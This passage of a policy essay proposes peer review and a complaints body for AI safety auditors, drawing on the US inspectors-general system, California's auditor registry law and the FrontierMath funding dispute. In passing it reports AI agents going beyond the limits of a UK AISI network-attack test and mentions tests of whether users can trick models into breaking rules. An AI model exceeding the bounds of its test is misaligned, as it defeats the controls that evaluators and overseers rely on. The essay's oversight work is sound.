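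Recent events support that warning. In 2025 Trump removed the special counsel, Hampton Dellinger, before his five-year term ended, and a former Republican Senate staffer, Charles Baldis, now holds the post. Transferring the Integrity Committee's work to the special counsel would make it harder for inspectors general to protect their friends, but an office under one presidential appointee would then decide matters that six people now vote on. Congress would also need to find someone else to handle complaints against the special counsel, which now go to the committee. A smaller change would let the council's members elect the committee's four inspectors general, so that one chair could not choose them all.

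Other proposals concern who becomes an inspector general. The council used to review possible nominees for the president, but Hull said its panel now advises only on inspectors general whom agencies choose. Greenblatt wants Congress to write the review of possible presidential nominees into law. Duckworth has proposed barring presidents from nominating people who served as political appointees in their own administrations. Her bill would have excluded Mason, but it would not stop a president from choosing a loyal supporter who had never worked in government. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Independent Acting IGs Act of 2025* (2025), appeals court judges would choose certain acting inspectors general. This might discourage politically motivated removals, since the president would have less control over who replaced an inspector general.

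Recent Supreme Court decisions limit Congress's power to protect inspectors general from removal. Greenblatt has considered automatic budget cuts as a penalty for improper firings, but he noted that a president who wanted to shrink an agency could fire its inspector general as "a great backdoor way to do it".

Federal News Network's *Focus on how a ‘good’ inspector general performs* (2026) proposes judging inspectors general by concrete measures of performance. This would be fairer to appointees with political pasts, who could show their independence through their work. The measures would need to be chosen carefully, because counting audits, for example, would reward an office for publishing many easy ones.

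Hull and Greenblatt also think inspectors general need to explain their work better to the public. OMB backed down in 2025 after senators from the president's party objected, and senators are more likely to object if their voters know what an inspector general does. Greenblatt cites Lucy Lang, New York State's inspector general, as a model. She promotes her office's work on social media and has written a comic book that uses dogs to explain the job.

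## Setting up peer review among AI safety auditors

An AI safety auditor is a person or unit, inside or outside an AI company, that checks the company's safety claims and practices against stated criteria. Several organisations now test AI models or write rules for testing them, but none of those described below regularly reads auditors' files to see whether their work is sound. A joint body in which auditors from several companies review one another is therefore only a proposal. The experience of inspectors general offers some evidence about which parts of it would work.

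### Who the peers could be

The closest match to an inspector general's office is an internal audit unit at an AI company. Its staff can see confidential material and would know what to look for in another company's files. But their jobs depend on the company they audit, much as a designated federal entity IG's job depends on the agency head. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on checking the developers of the most capable AI systems, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues consider internal audit alone too dependent to give credible assurance. Peer review would not fix this, because if a chief executive makes the unit drop a finding, the file may hold no trace of it for a reviewer to notice.

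The other candidates are outside evaluation organisations. METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of their most advanced AI agents, and SecureBio tests whether models could help someone cause a biological disaster. A developer cannot fire these evaluators, but it can deny them access next time.

Outside evaluators also know one another well. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, found that some of the same people appear on their boards and that their funders overlap. One METR board member had been a founding adviser at Transluce, another evaluator. Bak-Coleman is a harsh critic of the field, and such ties do not prove that anyone's work is bad. Inspectors general also move between one another's offices. But whoever assigns reviewers would need to know about these ties.

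### What exists in late 2026

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results in August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the public interface, with some safeguards relaxed. In tests for invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often and made more things up. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), Anthropic found none of the models seriously misaligned, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse.

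The companies tested each other's models but did not examine how well the other's safety staff did their jobs. The exercise showed why someone should. In one of OpenAI's tests of whether users could trick a model into breaking its rules, the Claude models matched o3 only after OpenAI accounted for its automatic grader's mistakes, so anyone who relied on the raw scores would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

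Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. Its founding principle, as Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) put it, is that AI companies should not "grade their own homework". In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as a think tank trying to make outside auditing of frontier AI "effective and universal". The audits he and his colleagues propose would go beyond testing models to cover the whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions.

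The paper also recommends that policymakers create an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that inspects the accountants of listed companies. It would set standards, examine the quality of audits and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that would gain business from compulsory audits, so their case for auditing should be treated with some caution. Their case for overseeing auditors is more persuasive, because that oversight would make their own work harder.

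The AI Evaluator Forum comes closest to an association of peers. It has twelve member organisations, and Transluce's *Governance* says that Transluce founded and chairs it. In December 2025 the forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, says it complies by requesting versions of a model without safety filters, refusing any funding that depends on the results, and keeping control of its own analysis. These are good rules, but SecureBio is reporting on its own compliance.

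The forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), calls for evaluators who work inside AI companies to have protection from retaliation, freedom to publish and the same access as highly privileged employees. None of its five conditions provides for review of the evaluators' work.

AI companies have their own association, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes how member firms use outsiders to confirm safety claims "where appropriate", which leaves much to the discretion of the firm being assessed.

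Governments have begun to pay attention to the evaluators themselves. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, issued guidance on automated testing in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the EU's AI Office held on how qualified and independent outside evaluators should be.

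According to Brundage and colleagues, existing rules generally require AI companies only to have some kind of safety and security policy. California went further in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law that sets standards for "independent verification organizations" and another that creates a registry of evaluators. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether companies must have evaluators on site and whether the state should define an adequate audit.

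| Body or rule | What it examines or regulates | Does it check auditors? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic's 2025 exercise | Each other's public models | No |
| AVERI | Researches how to audit whole companies | No, but it proposes a body that would |
| AI Evaluator Forum | The terms on which evaluators work | It sets rules; SecureBio declares its own compliance |
| Frontier Model Forum | How its members use outside assessments | No |
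| International network of government institutes | Methods for automated testing | It gives guidance |
| California's two laws of 2026 | Verification organisations and evaluators | Partly, through standards and a registry |

California's laws are the most promising of these because they apply to the auditors. How the state carries out these laws will determine whether anyone reads an auditor's files.

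### A standard to review against

The council's experience supports using a standard written by outsiders, like the Yellow Book. AI auditing has no equivalent. Brundage and colleagues found no accepted criteria detailed enough for auditing frontier systems.

AEF-1 is an obvious place to start, but evaluators wrote it, and it mainly covers access, independence and openness. An evaluator could satisfy it and still run a bad test. It may also be too lax about conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1's employment check overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that it requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but doesn't clearly forbid control by one. Those gaps would matter even more if the reviewers worked for competitors.

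A peer review standard should therefore add questions about the work. Did the auditors test the version of the model that the company released? Did a person check a sample of the automatic grader's decisions? Did the auditors abandon any tests, and if so, why? This last question comes from the council's peer reviewers, who ask about cancelled audits.

Reviewers should also ask how auditors keep their own tests under control. On July 25, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began a test in which AI agents attacked simulated computer networks. On August 3, it told OpenAI that agents had gone beyond the limits of the test. UK AISI identified 19 such events, two of them involving an OpenAI model. A reviewer could ask how the testers had enforced the limits and whether they could have noticed these events sooner.

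Such a standard would be hard to keep current. GAO took six years to revise its 2018 Yellow Book, publishing the new edition in 2024, and an AI test can become obsolete within months. A workable compromise would be to change the goals rarely and the checklist perhaps twice a year. Reviewers could then judge each piece of work by the edition that applied to it, as the council does, so that nobody fails for not using a method that did not yet exist.

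### Six units in a circle

The AI industry differs most from the federal government in how reviewers can be matched, because there are so few AI companies. Suppose six AI companies each have an internal audit unit, and the units are labeled A to F and arranged in a circle. Each unit reviews one other unit a year. In the first year it reviews the unit one place along, in the second year two places along, in the third year five, and in the fourth year four.

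| Round | Places along | A reviews | B reviews | C reviews | D reviews | E reviews | F reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One | B | C | D | E | F | A |
| 2 | Two | C | D | E | F | A | B |
| 3 | Five | F | A | B | C | D | E |
| 4 | Four | E | F | A | B | C | D |

No two units review each other in the same round. (Moving three places along would break this rule, because A and D would review each other.) But each of the six units is later reviewed by the two units it reviewed in rounds 1 and 2. For example, A reviews B in round 1 and C in round 2, then B reviews A in round 3 and C reviews A in round 4.

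Rearranging the schedule does not help much. Six units form only 15 pairs, and each round uses six of them. After two rounds only three pairs are left, so at least three of the six reviews in the third round must repeat an earlier match or reverse it.

A group of *n* units can complete (*n* − 1)/2 rounds, rounded down, before it has to repeat or reverse a match.

| Size of group | Rounds with new pairs | Time at one round every three years | Time at one round a year |
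|---|---|---|---|
| 6 units | 2 | 6 years | 2 years |
| 12 units | 5 | 15 years | 5 years |
| 72 offices | 35 | 105 years | 35 years |

If any of the council's 72 offices could review any other, an office might never be reviewed by one it had reviewed itself. In practice the council groups offices by size, which makes the wait for such a return review considerably shorter. Homeland Security's office reviewed the Justice Department's seven years after Justice's had passed it, and by then many of the people involved could have moved on. In the AI circle the wait is two years, and it would be shorter if auditors reviewed one another more often to keep up with new methods.

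Suppose A discovers that B's auditors cleared a model without noticing that their grader was broken. The evidence supports a low rating, but A knows that B will be reading A's files in two years, perhaps with the same people in charge, so A may decide that the problem was minor. If A does give the low rating, B could take revenge in round 3. Even if B is fair and finds real faults, A can dismiss the criticism as revenge, and outsiders will struggle to tell who is right.

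Commercial rivalry, by contrast, gives AI companies a reason to rate each other harshly. An inspector general gains nothing when another agency's auditors look incompetent, but an AI company might win customers if a competitor's safety checks got a bad rating. Readers would have reason to suspect that a reviewer gave a generous rating as a favour or a harsh one to hurt a competitor.

The units could instead alternate between the first two rounds forever. A would then review only B and C, and only E and F would review A, so no unit would ever judge its own reviewer. But each unit would have the same two reviewers every time. Those reviewers could become too friendly with the auditors they review, and would never catch a mistake that they also make.

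### When to bring in outsiders

A sensible rule would require an outside member, with a vote on the rating, whenever the unit under review had judged its reviewer in the previous two rounds. Under the schedule with four different rounds, six AI companies would need an outside member for every review from round 3 onwards, whereas the council can treat outside help as optional.

If outsiders joined every team, the schedule that alternates between two rounds would probably be better. It prevents direct retaliation, and the outsiders could provide the fresh view that the same two reviewers lack.

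Outsiders could also repeat some reviews in full. If they picked two of the six at random each year, after the peers had finished, the peers would not know in advance which reviews would be repeated. A reviewer who was always lenient would have a one in three chance of being checked each year, and about an 80% chance of being checked at least once over four years (1 − (2/3)⁴). A check would catch the leniency only if the outsiders could recognise it.

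Disputes over ratings also need an outsider. Under the council's 2014 procedure, the reviewing office made the final decision. This protected reviewers who held firm but didn't address the risk that a reviewer would give in. The outsider should compare the first draft with the final report and ask why any rating improved.

Finding suitable outsiders will be hard. An evaluation organisation that hopes to test B's next model has a reason to review B's auditors leniently. Bak-Coleman argues similarly that AEF-1 cannot stop the promise of future access from influencing an evaluator's present work. Government institutes, academics and retired auditors from other industries have fewer such ties, though some would need technical help.

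Outside evaluators could instead join the circle as peers. Six company units and the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum would make a group of 18, which could complete eight rounds of reviews before repeating or reversing a match. This would weaken the threat of retaliation, but evaluators may know little about running an internal audit, and some would review companies they depend on for access.

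Peer review would also need funding. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pool money in a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum could help start. The plan is meant for assessments of AI systems, but the fund could also pay for outside reviewers. The companies should commit the money several years ahead and, unlike inspectors general, have no vote on the budget for their own oversight.

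### Getting into the files

The council's reviewers work for the same government as the people they review. They need security clearances for classified audits, but they have no commercial use for what they read. An AI company's files may describe how it trains its models, where its security is weak and what it will release next. Brundage and colleagues note that even sharing an outside auditor can make companies worry about leaks. An auditor employed by a rival would worry them much more.

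One proposal is to borrow from company mergers, where a "clean team" may read confidential documents but has no part in decisions that the documents could influence. Reviewers could read the files on the company's premises or on devices that it monitors. A reviewer from a rival should also stay out of model development for some time afterwards. Material that a rival should never see could go only to the outside member.

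Peer review could undermine the auditors' own privacy. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need privacy from the companies they test, or others cannot fully trust the results. If reviewers from company A read the test questions that company B's auditors use, A could train its next model on them and make it look safer than it is. SecureBio keeps some questions entirely private and marks others so that it can tell if they leak. Peer reviewers could inspect such questions on screen without taking copies.

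Competition law is another problem that inspectors general do not have. US law forbids competitors from agreeing to fix prices or limit what they sell. If six companies agreed that none would release a model until a competitor's auditors approved it, a court might treat that as an agreement to restrict supply. Even telling each other their release dates could be risky. The joint body should rate only auditors, leave decisions about releases to each company and its regulators, and ask the competition authorities for guidance before it starts.

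Companies will sometimes refuse access. The council's reports disclose such a refusal as a scope limitation, but the office can still pass. That rule would be too lenient for AI audits because an AI company can invoke trade secrets far more often than an inspector general can. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses without adequate justification. Peer reviewers should do the same, so that a unit can't protect its rating by withholding its worst audit.

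### Choosing audits and repeating tests

Peer reviewers should be less likely to miss a bad audit at an AI audit unit than at an inspector general's office, because the unit would probably complete fewer audits. If a unit completes eight audits a year and one is badly flawed, reviewers who read five at random have a 62.5% chance of picking the flawed one. At an inspector general's office with 40 audits, the chance is 12.5%.

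The reviewers should choose the audits themselves, as the council's teams do, and keep their choice secret until they arrive. They should include at least one audit that cleared a model without reservations, since the reports that Homeland Security's inspector general retracted were flattering.

AI auditors have a major advantage over inspectors general because reviewers can repeat part of the audit. If the company has kept a copy of the model, reviewers can ask it the same questions, whereas an inspector general's reviewers can't recreate an event such as the first week of a flood. The company should be required to keep a copy until the review is over.

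A second run will not match the first exactly. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* explains that the same input can produce different outputs, sometimes just by chance. Suppose the auditors reported that a model complied with 2% of dangerous requests, and reviewers repeat 200 of the requests. If the auditors were right, the model should comply with about four. It would comply with seven or more by chance about 11% of the time, so seven would not prove that the auditors did bad work. It would comply with nine or more only about 2% of the time, so the auditors should have to explain a result that high.

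Repeating a whole audit would be expensive. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, so repeating one for each of the six units would cost $1.8 million to $3.6 million a round. Reviewers could usually repeat the few tests that mattered most to the conclusion instead, and read the files for the rest.

### Ratings and what the public sees

The council's three ratings are easy to understand and would suit AI auditors, with a few changes. Under the 2014 rules, an isolated deficiency seldom lowered an office's rating. That is reasonable for an office with dozens of audits, but for an AI auditor, a single mistake about whether a model can help build a biological weapon could outweigh a year of good work. Reviewers should therefore state whether the evidence supported the conclusion of each audit they read, in addition to giving the overall rating.

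Peer review of AI auditors should also omit the exception that kept poor supervision of private accounting firms from affecting an inspector general's rating. Brundage and colleagues expect AI auditors to rely heavily on subcontractors, because few organisations have experts in everything from hacking to biology. With the same exception, poor supervision of work on the most dangerous subjects might not affect an auditor's rating.

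Reviewers should also check whether an audit claims too much. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels". Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the first level, and mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves at the second. If a report claims the second level but the auditors took the company's word about which model it had released, the reviewers should say so.

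AI companies will want to keep much more of a peer review secret than inspectors general do, often with good reason. For example, describing a gap in a biological test could help someone exploit the gap. Canada's AI safety institute recommends disclosing an evaluation's aim and method while withholding dangerous details, according to a summary by UK AISI.

AI developers should not decide alone what to remove from a published peer review report. SecureBio lets developers point out confidential business information but does not let them hide bad results, and it tells readers whether the removals materially affect its conclusions. Peer review reports could follow the same rules. They should always include the rating, the number of audits the reviewers read, any refusal of access, and whether the peers and the outside member disagreed.

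### Following up

Homeland Security's audit office never had the extra review that its reviewers requested in 2018. To prevent this, an AI body should set a date for the follow-up visit in the original report, perhaps three months ahead, and disclose publicly if the visit doesn't happen by then. Someone other than the original reviewer should make the visit, so that nobody has to admit misjudging the fix.

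A three-year cycle would be far too slow. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its systems. A rating of the auditors should stay valid longer, because it concerns how they work. But a major change in their methods, or a serious incident involving a model they had cleared, should trigger a new review.

The council's only automatic penalty, a ban on reviewing others, would work badly in a small circle. If one of the council's 72 offices loses the right to review, the others can share its work. In a circle of six units, a ban on one leaves five reviewers for six units, and an outsider has to do the sixth review.

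Unless the law requires B to take part in peer review, as it does inspectors general, B could also respond to a bad rating by leaving. Until legislators create such a requirement, customers and insurers could refuse to rely on audits by a unit that has no current review. If the law allows, California could require a review for staying on its new registry, but that would apply to the internal units only if they also have to register.

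## Handling complaints against AI safety auditors

Peer reviewers read files, and an auditor's misconduct may leave no trace in them. A joint body of AI safety auditors would therefore also need to hear complaints about people, as the Integrity Committee does for inspectors general. No such body exists, and the design below is a proposal. It would mainly face four kinds of misconduct:

- An auditor hides a payment, contract or job offer that could influence the work.
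- An auditor softens a finding without new evidence, for example by cutting a failed test from the final report after the company mentions next year's contract.
- An auditor misuses confidential access, perhaps by telling a rival how a model works.
- An auditor punishes employees who report any of this.

Peer review should handle honest mistakes. An auditor who fails to notice a broken grader may need training, but keeping quiet about one to please the company is misconduct.

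Misuse of access is becoming a larger risk because evaluators have begun to work inside AI companies. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends making such arrangements continuous, but warns that evaluators on site may come across secrets unrelated to their work. It suggests supervising evaluators, limiting what they take away, and writing cooling-off periods into their contracts.

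### The FrontierMath dispute

One well-documented dispute over an undisclosed tie to an AI company involved a benchmark rather than an audit. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, announced FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems for testing AI models, without disclosing that OpenAI had paid for it. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and could see the solutions to all but a planned set of 50. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only in time for the launch of OpenAI's o3 model on December 20.

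OpenAI reported that o3 solved 25.2% of the problems, compared with 2.0% for the best earlier model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. A new version of Epoch's paper thanked OpenAI for its "support" but did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems or could see them.

In January 2025 a contractor on the project objected in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The mathematicians who wrote the problems had signed confidentiality agreements and avoided email to prevent leaks, but many did not know that an AI company already had the problems. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that the organisation had made a mistake. Epoch's contract prevented it from naming OpenAI, but it had told only some contributors that an AI company was paying when it could have told them all.

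Besiroglu added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Critics wanted the promise in writing, though one contributor doubted that anyone could check whether OpenAI kept it. Others pointed out that OpenAI could still benefit by testing experimental models on the problems to see which changes helped.

A complaints body could have upheld the charge of a hidden tie, because Epoch admitted the facts. It would probably have had to leave the suspicion about training unproven, because the critics had no direct evidence. Epoch's lead mathematician thought the score was genuine but acknowledged that Epoch had not yet verified it.

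Epoch's plan to withhold 50 solutions could expose flagrant cheating but not a modest advantage. A model that can solve 25% of such problems without cheating would usually solve from 7 to 19 of the 50, or 14% to 38%.

Epoch also promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part. Epoch AI's *Funders* now lists Epoch's work for AI companies, including a 2026 audit of FrontierMath data with OpenAI, though the list may omit engagements under $30,000. It also discloses that Epoch holds some AI and semiconductor stocks. These changes are improvements, but Epoch wrote the new rules itself and no outsider enforces them.

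### Current rules and their enforcement

AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, relies on evaluators to declare their own compliance. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The law requires these auditors to be competent and financially independent but does not specify who decides which auditors qualify, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).

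California's registry law is more detailed. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), starting January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may carry out audits for compliance with state law. They may not audit systems they helped build, or companies with which they have ties likely to impair their independence. Individual auditors may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. An auditing firm may not retaliate against employees who report violations to the state. Anyone may report misconduct through a state website.

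However, the state agency is allowed, but not required, to investigate a report. Earlier drafts barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it and limited what confidential information they could disclose. The final text contains neither rule, although the agency can adopt further standards of conduct.

The law would probably not have covered FrontierMath, which was not a compliance audit. The law's protection for an auditor's employees also might not extend to a contractor. It seems to exclude companies' internal audit units too, because it defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system "on behalf of a third party".

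### Designing the complaints process

Anyone should be able to complain, including contractors and rival auditors. About 97% of the complaints the Integrity Committee received never became cases. An AI body could make sorting easier by asking complainants to name the auditor, the audit and the kind of misconduct. Staff should be able to question anonymous complainants through a secure mailbox, and members should have to exempt complaints from their confidentiality agreements. AI companies could complain too, but a complaint should not pause an audit, or companies would use complaints to stop unwelcome audits.

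Two people with different employers should read every complaint. At the Integrity Committee, nobody rechecked the complaints that the program manager considered frivolous. An AI body would have less excuse for skipping a second reading, which would take about 67 hours a year if there were 200 complaints and each took 20 minutes.

Outsiders should hold most seats on the panel that decides cases. Gail Ennis kept her seat on the Integrity Committee while it investigated her, so her fellow members had to judge a colleague. Six company audit units that review one another would have even more conflicts. After two rounds of the peer review schedule proposed earlier, only one of the other five units would have neither reviewed the accused unit nor been reviewed by it. A panel of seven could have three auditors, who understand the work, and four outsiders, such as retired judges and auditors from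 other industries. Any member under investigation should step aside until the case ends.

The body should hire investigators who do not work for an AI company or another auditor. GAO examined five Integrity Committee investigations and found no evidence in the files that anyone had checked the borrowed investigators' independence. Each investigator for an AI body should declare any interests before seeing the evidence. When a case turns on a technical question, the investigators could consult evaluators who took no part in the original audit, as Kalkar and colleagues propose for disputed findings.

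Time limits need to be much shorter than the time the Integrity Committee has taken. The shortest of those five investigations took 427 days. Leading AI companies release a new model about every two months on average, so a company could release seven models in that time while still using the auditor under investigation. A panel could probably decide most cases about hidden ties within 30 days, since these cases depend on contracts and payments. Cases about softened findings might need 120 days. According to GAO, the Defense Department's inspector general tells whistleblowers if it can't finish their cases within 180 days. An AI panel should likewise warn complainants about delays.

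The accused should have more time to comment on a draft report than the ten days the Integrity Committee allows. Twenty working days would be fairer to a small evaluator with no lawyer on its staff. The accused should also see the panel's proposed conclusions and any evidence in their favour.

When the panel publishes a decision, it should give reasons for upholding or rejecting each allegation. In four of GAO's five cases, the Integrity Committee disagreed with its investigators' conclusions without properly explaining why. AI companies will want to remove secrets from these decisions. Charnock and colleagues would let a developer redact only narrowly defined sensitive information from an evaluator's report, and have the evaluator state whether the redactions affect the conclusions. The panel could follow the same rule. For complaints it rejects, publishing yearly totals for each kind of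 allegation would be safer than publishing anonymous summaries, because there are so few AI auditors that readers could often identify the accused.

Finally, the body needs the power to impose sanctions itself. The Integrity Committee could only recommend discipline for Joseph Cuffari, who stayed in office. An AI body could order an auditor to correct a report, suspend the auditor from new audits or expel it. Kalkar and colleagues would also make evaluators whose conclusions lack support pay for new analysis. If the panel finds that an auditor softened one report, it should have someone recheck the auditor's other recent work for the same company.

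### When the company can dismiss its auditor

The biggest difference from the Integrity Committee is who receives the findings. The committee's findings go to the president or an agency head, who are public officials, and voters or Congress can demand to know why an inspector general still has a job. An AI company's auditors depend on the company for their jobs or access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe AI models risk losing access or facing legal threats.

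If an audited company alone decided what to do about the panel's findings, it could keep an auditor who had committed a serious offence and punish one who had committed a lesser offence. Suppose the panel finds that an auditor softened a report about the company's model. The company benefited from this, so it has little reason to dismiss the auditor. But if the panel finds that an auditor who recently criticised the company failed to disclose a small consulting fee, the company has a respectable excuse to get rid of a critic.

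The panel should therefore also send its findings to the company's board, its regulators and any customers who rely on the audits. A company that wants to dismiss an auditor or withdraw access within a year of a critical report should have to give the panel 30 days' notice and its reasons. This requirement borrows from the law on removing inspectors general and has the same weakness.

Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts, has stronger protection. A trust holds the members' contracts, and no one can end a contract without the trustees' consent, according to Kalkar and colleagues. An AI body could hold outside auditors' contracts in the same way. Internal auditors would be harder to protect because they would still be the company's employees.

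### Giving the findings force

| Source of force | What a sanctioned auditor loses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Membership conditions | Its place in the joint body | It can leave and keep its clients |
| Accreditation | A credential | Clients may not ask for one |
| A regulator's recognition | The right to do audits that the law requires | The regulator may not act, and voluntary audits are exempt |
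| Insurance or customer contracts | Clients who need an acceptable auditor | Insurers and customers may not insist |

A regulator's recognition would be the most powerful, since neither the auditor nor the company could ignore its loss. Once California's registry opens, removal from it will end an auditor's right to do compliance audits in the state. The agency must first give the auditor written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. An Ohio bill would let the state revoke the licence of an evaluator that loses its independence.

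Connecticut gives companies an incentive to choose auditors carefully. In the state's pilot programme, a company that passes verification can obtain "evidentiary support" for use in civil cases, according to Kalkar and colleagues. That support would presumably be less useful if a panel had found misconduct by the auditor.

An AI body could begin with membership conditions and contracts, because neither requires new legislation. Each company would promise not to rely on a suspended auditor for its public safety claims, and insurers could make that promise a condition of coverage. The outside members should decide on suspensions, since a court might see a ban imposed by competing auditors as an illegal boycott. The body could then ask regulators to treat its findings as grounds for their own investigations.

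### Paying for the body

The inspectors general's council had millions of dollars in its account in 2025, but it closed because the White House budget office would not release the money. A body that handles complaints against AI safety auditors would need several funders and control of its own account.

Kalkar and colleagues compare several ways to fund AI evaluation that could also work for a complaints body. The board that oversees US accounting firms collects a compulsory fee from listed companies and brokers, and can take legal action if they do not pay. The US government and vehicle makers both fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution. Clothing brands that choose to sign the International Accord, a workplace safety agreement, pay for it on a sliding scale. Kalkar and colleagues favour compulsory fees, paid into a pool that neither companies nor evaluators control.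 Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeat tests and incidents, and the funders could not veto its use.

A cap on each payer's share would also help. Suppose the body spends $2 million a year and has $4 million in reserve. If a company that pays 40% of the budget withdraws, the reserve can cover the gap for five years. If no company pays more than 20%, the reserve can cover the loss of any one company for at least ten years. If every company stops paying, the reserve lasts two years, less time than the longest investigation GAO examined. The body should therefore set aside the full expected cost of each case when the case opens.

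Until a law makes payment compulsory, companies could pay several years in advance into an irrevocable trust whose trustees can spend the money without anyone else's approval. Charitable foundations could contribute too, but the cap should also apply to them. Epoch AI reports that Coefficient Giving gave it $22.7 million in October 2026, and a foundation that gives an evaluator that much has a stake in complaints against it.

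### The case against a complaints body

It may be too early to create a panel to handle complaints against AI safety auditors. The California Chamber of Commerce called the state's registry "premature" because AI auditing lacks objective standards for judging auditors, according to Citizen Portal. That lack of standards is a good reason not to punish auditors for their choice of methods. It is a weaker argument against rules on hidden payments or retaliation, which a panel can judge without deciding how best to test a model.

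The body might also have few cases. The Integrity Committee completes three or four investigations a year for about 72 offices. At the same rate, six company audit units and the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum would lead to less than one investigation a year. The number could be higher, because AI auditors face commercial temptations that inspectors general do not, but a large permanent staff would be hard to justify.

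A complaints body could make auditing worse. Companies could file complaints to intimidate their critics, and a small nonprofit would have to spend time and pay legal fees to answer even a baseless one. Legislators might also treat a voluntary body as a reason not to regulate auditors.

Publicity can sometimes substitute for a formal panel. Fortune was covering the FrontierMath dispute by January 21 (Meyer, 2025, *'Manipulative and disgraceful'*), and Epoch apologised and changed its rules without being ordered to. But this depended on a contractor who was willing to complain in public and on Epoch's candour about its contract, and outsiders still could not check how OpenAI had used the problems.

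These objections are reasons to start small, with a part-time panel and investigators hired for each case. At first the panel could handle complaints about hidden ties, misuse of access and retaliation. It could take up complaints about softened findings only if drafts or messages suggest that an auditor gave in to pressure. If California's agency investigates complaints vigorously after 2029, the panel could leave complaints about compliance audits there to the state and concentrate on those about voluntary evaluations and internal audit units.
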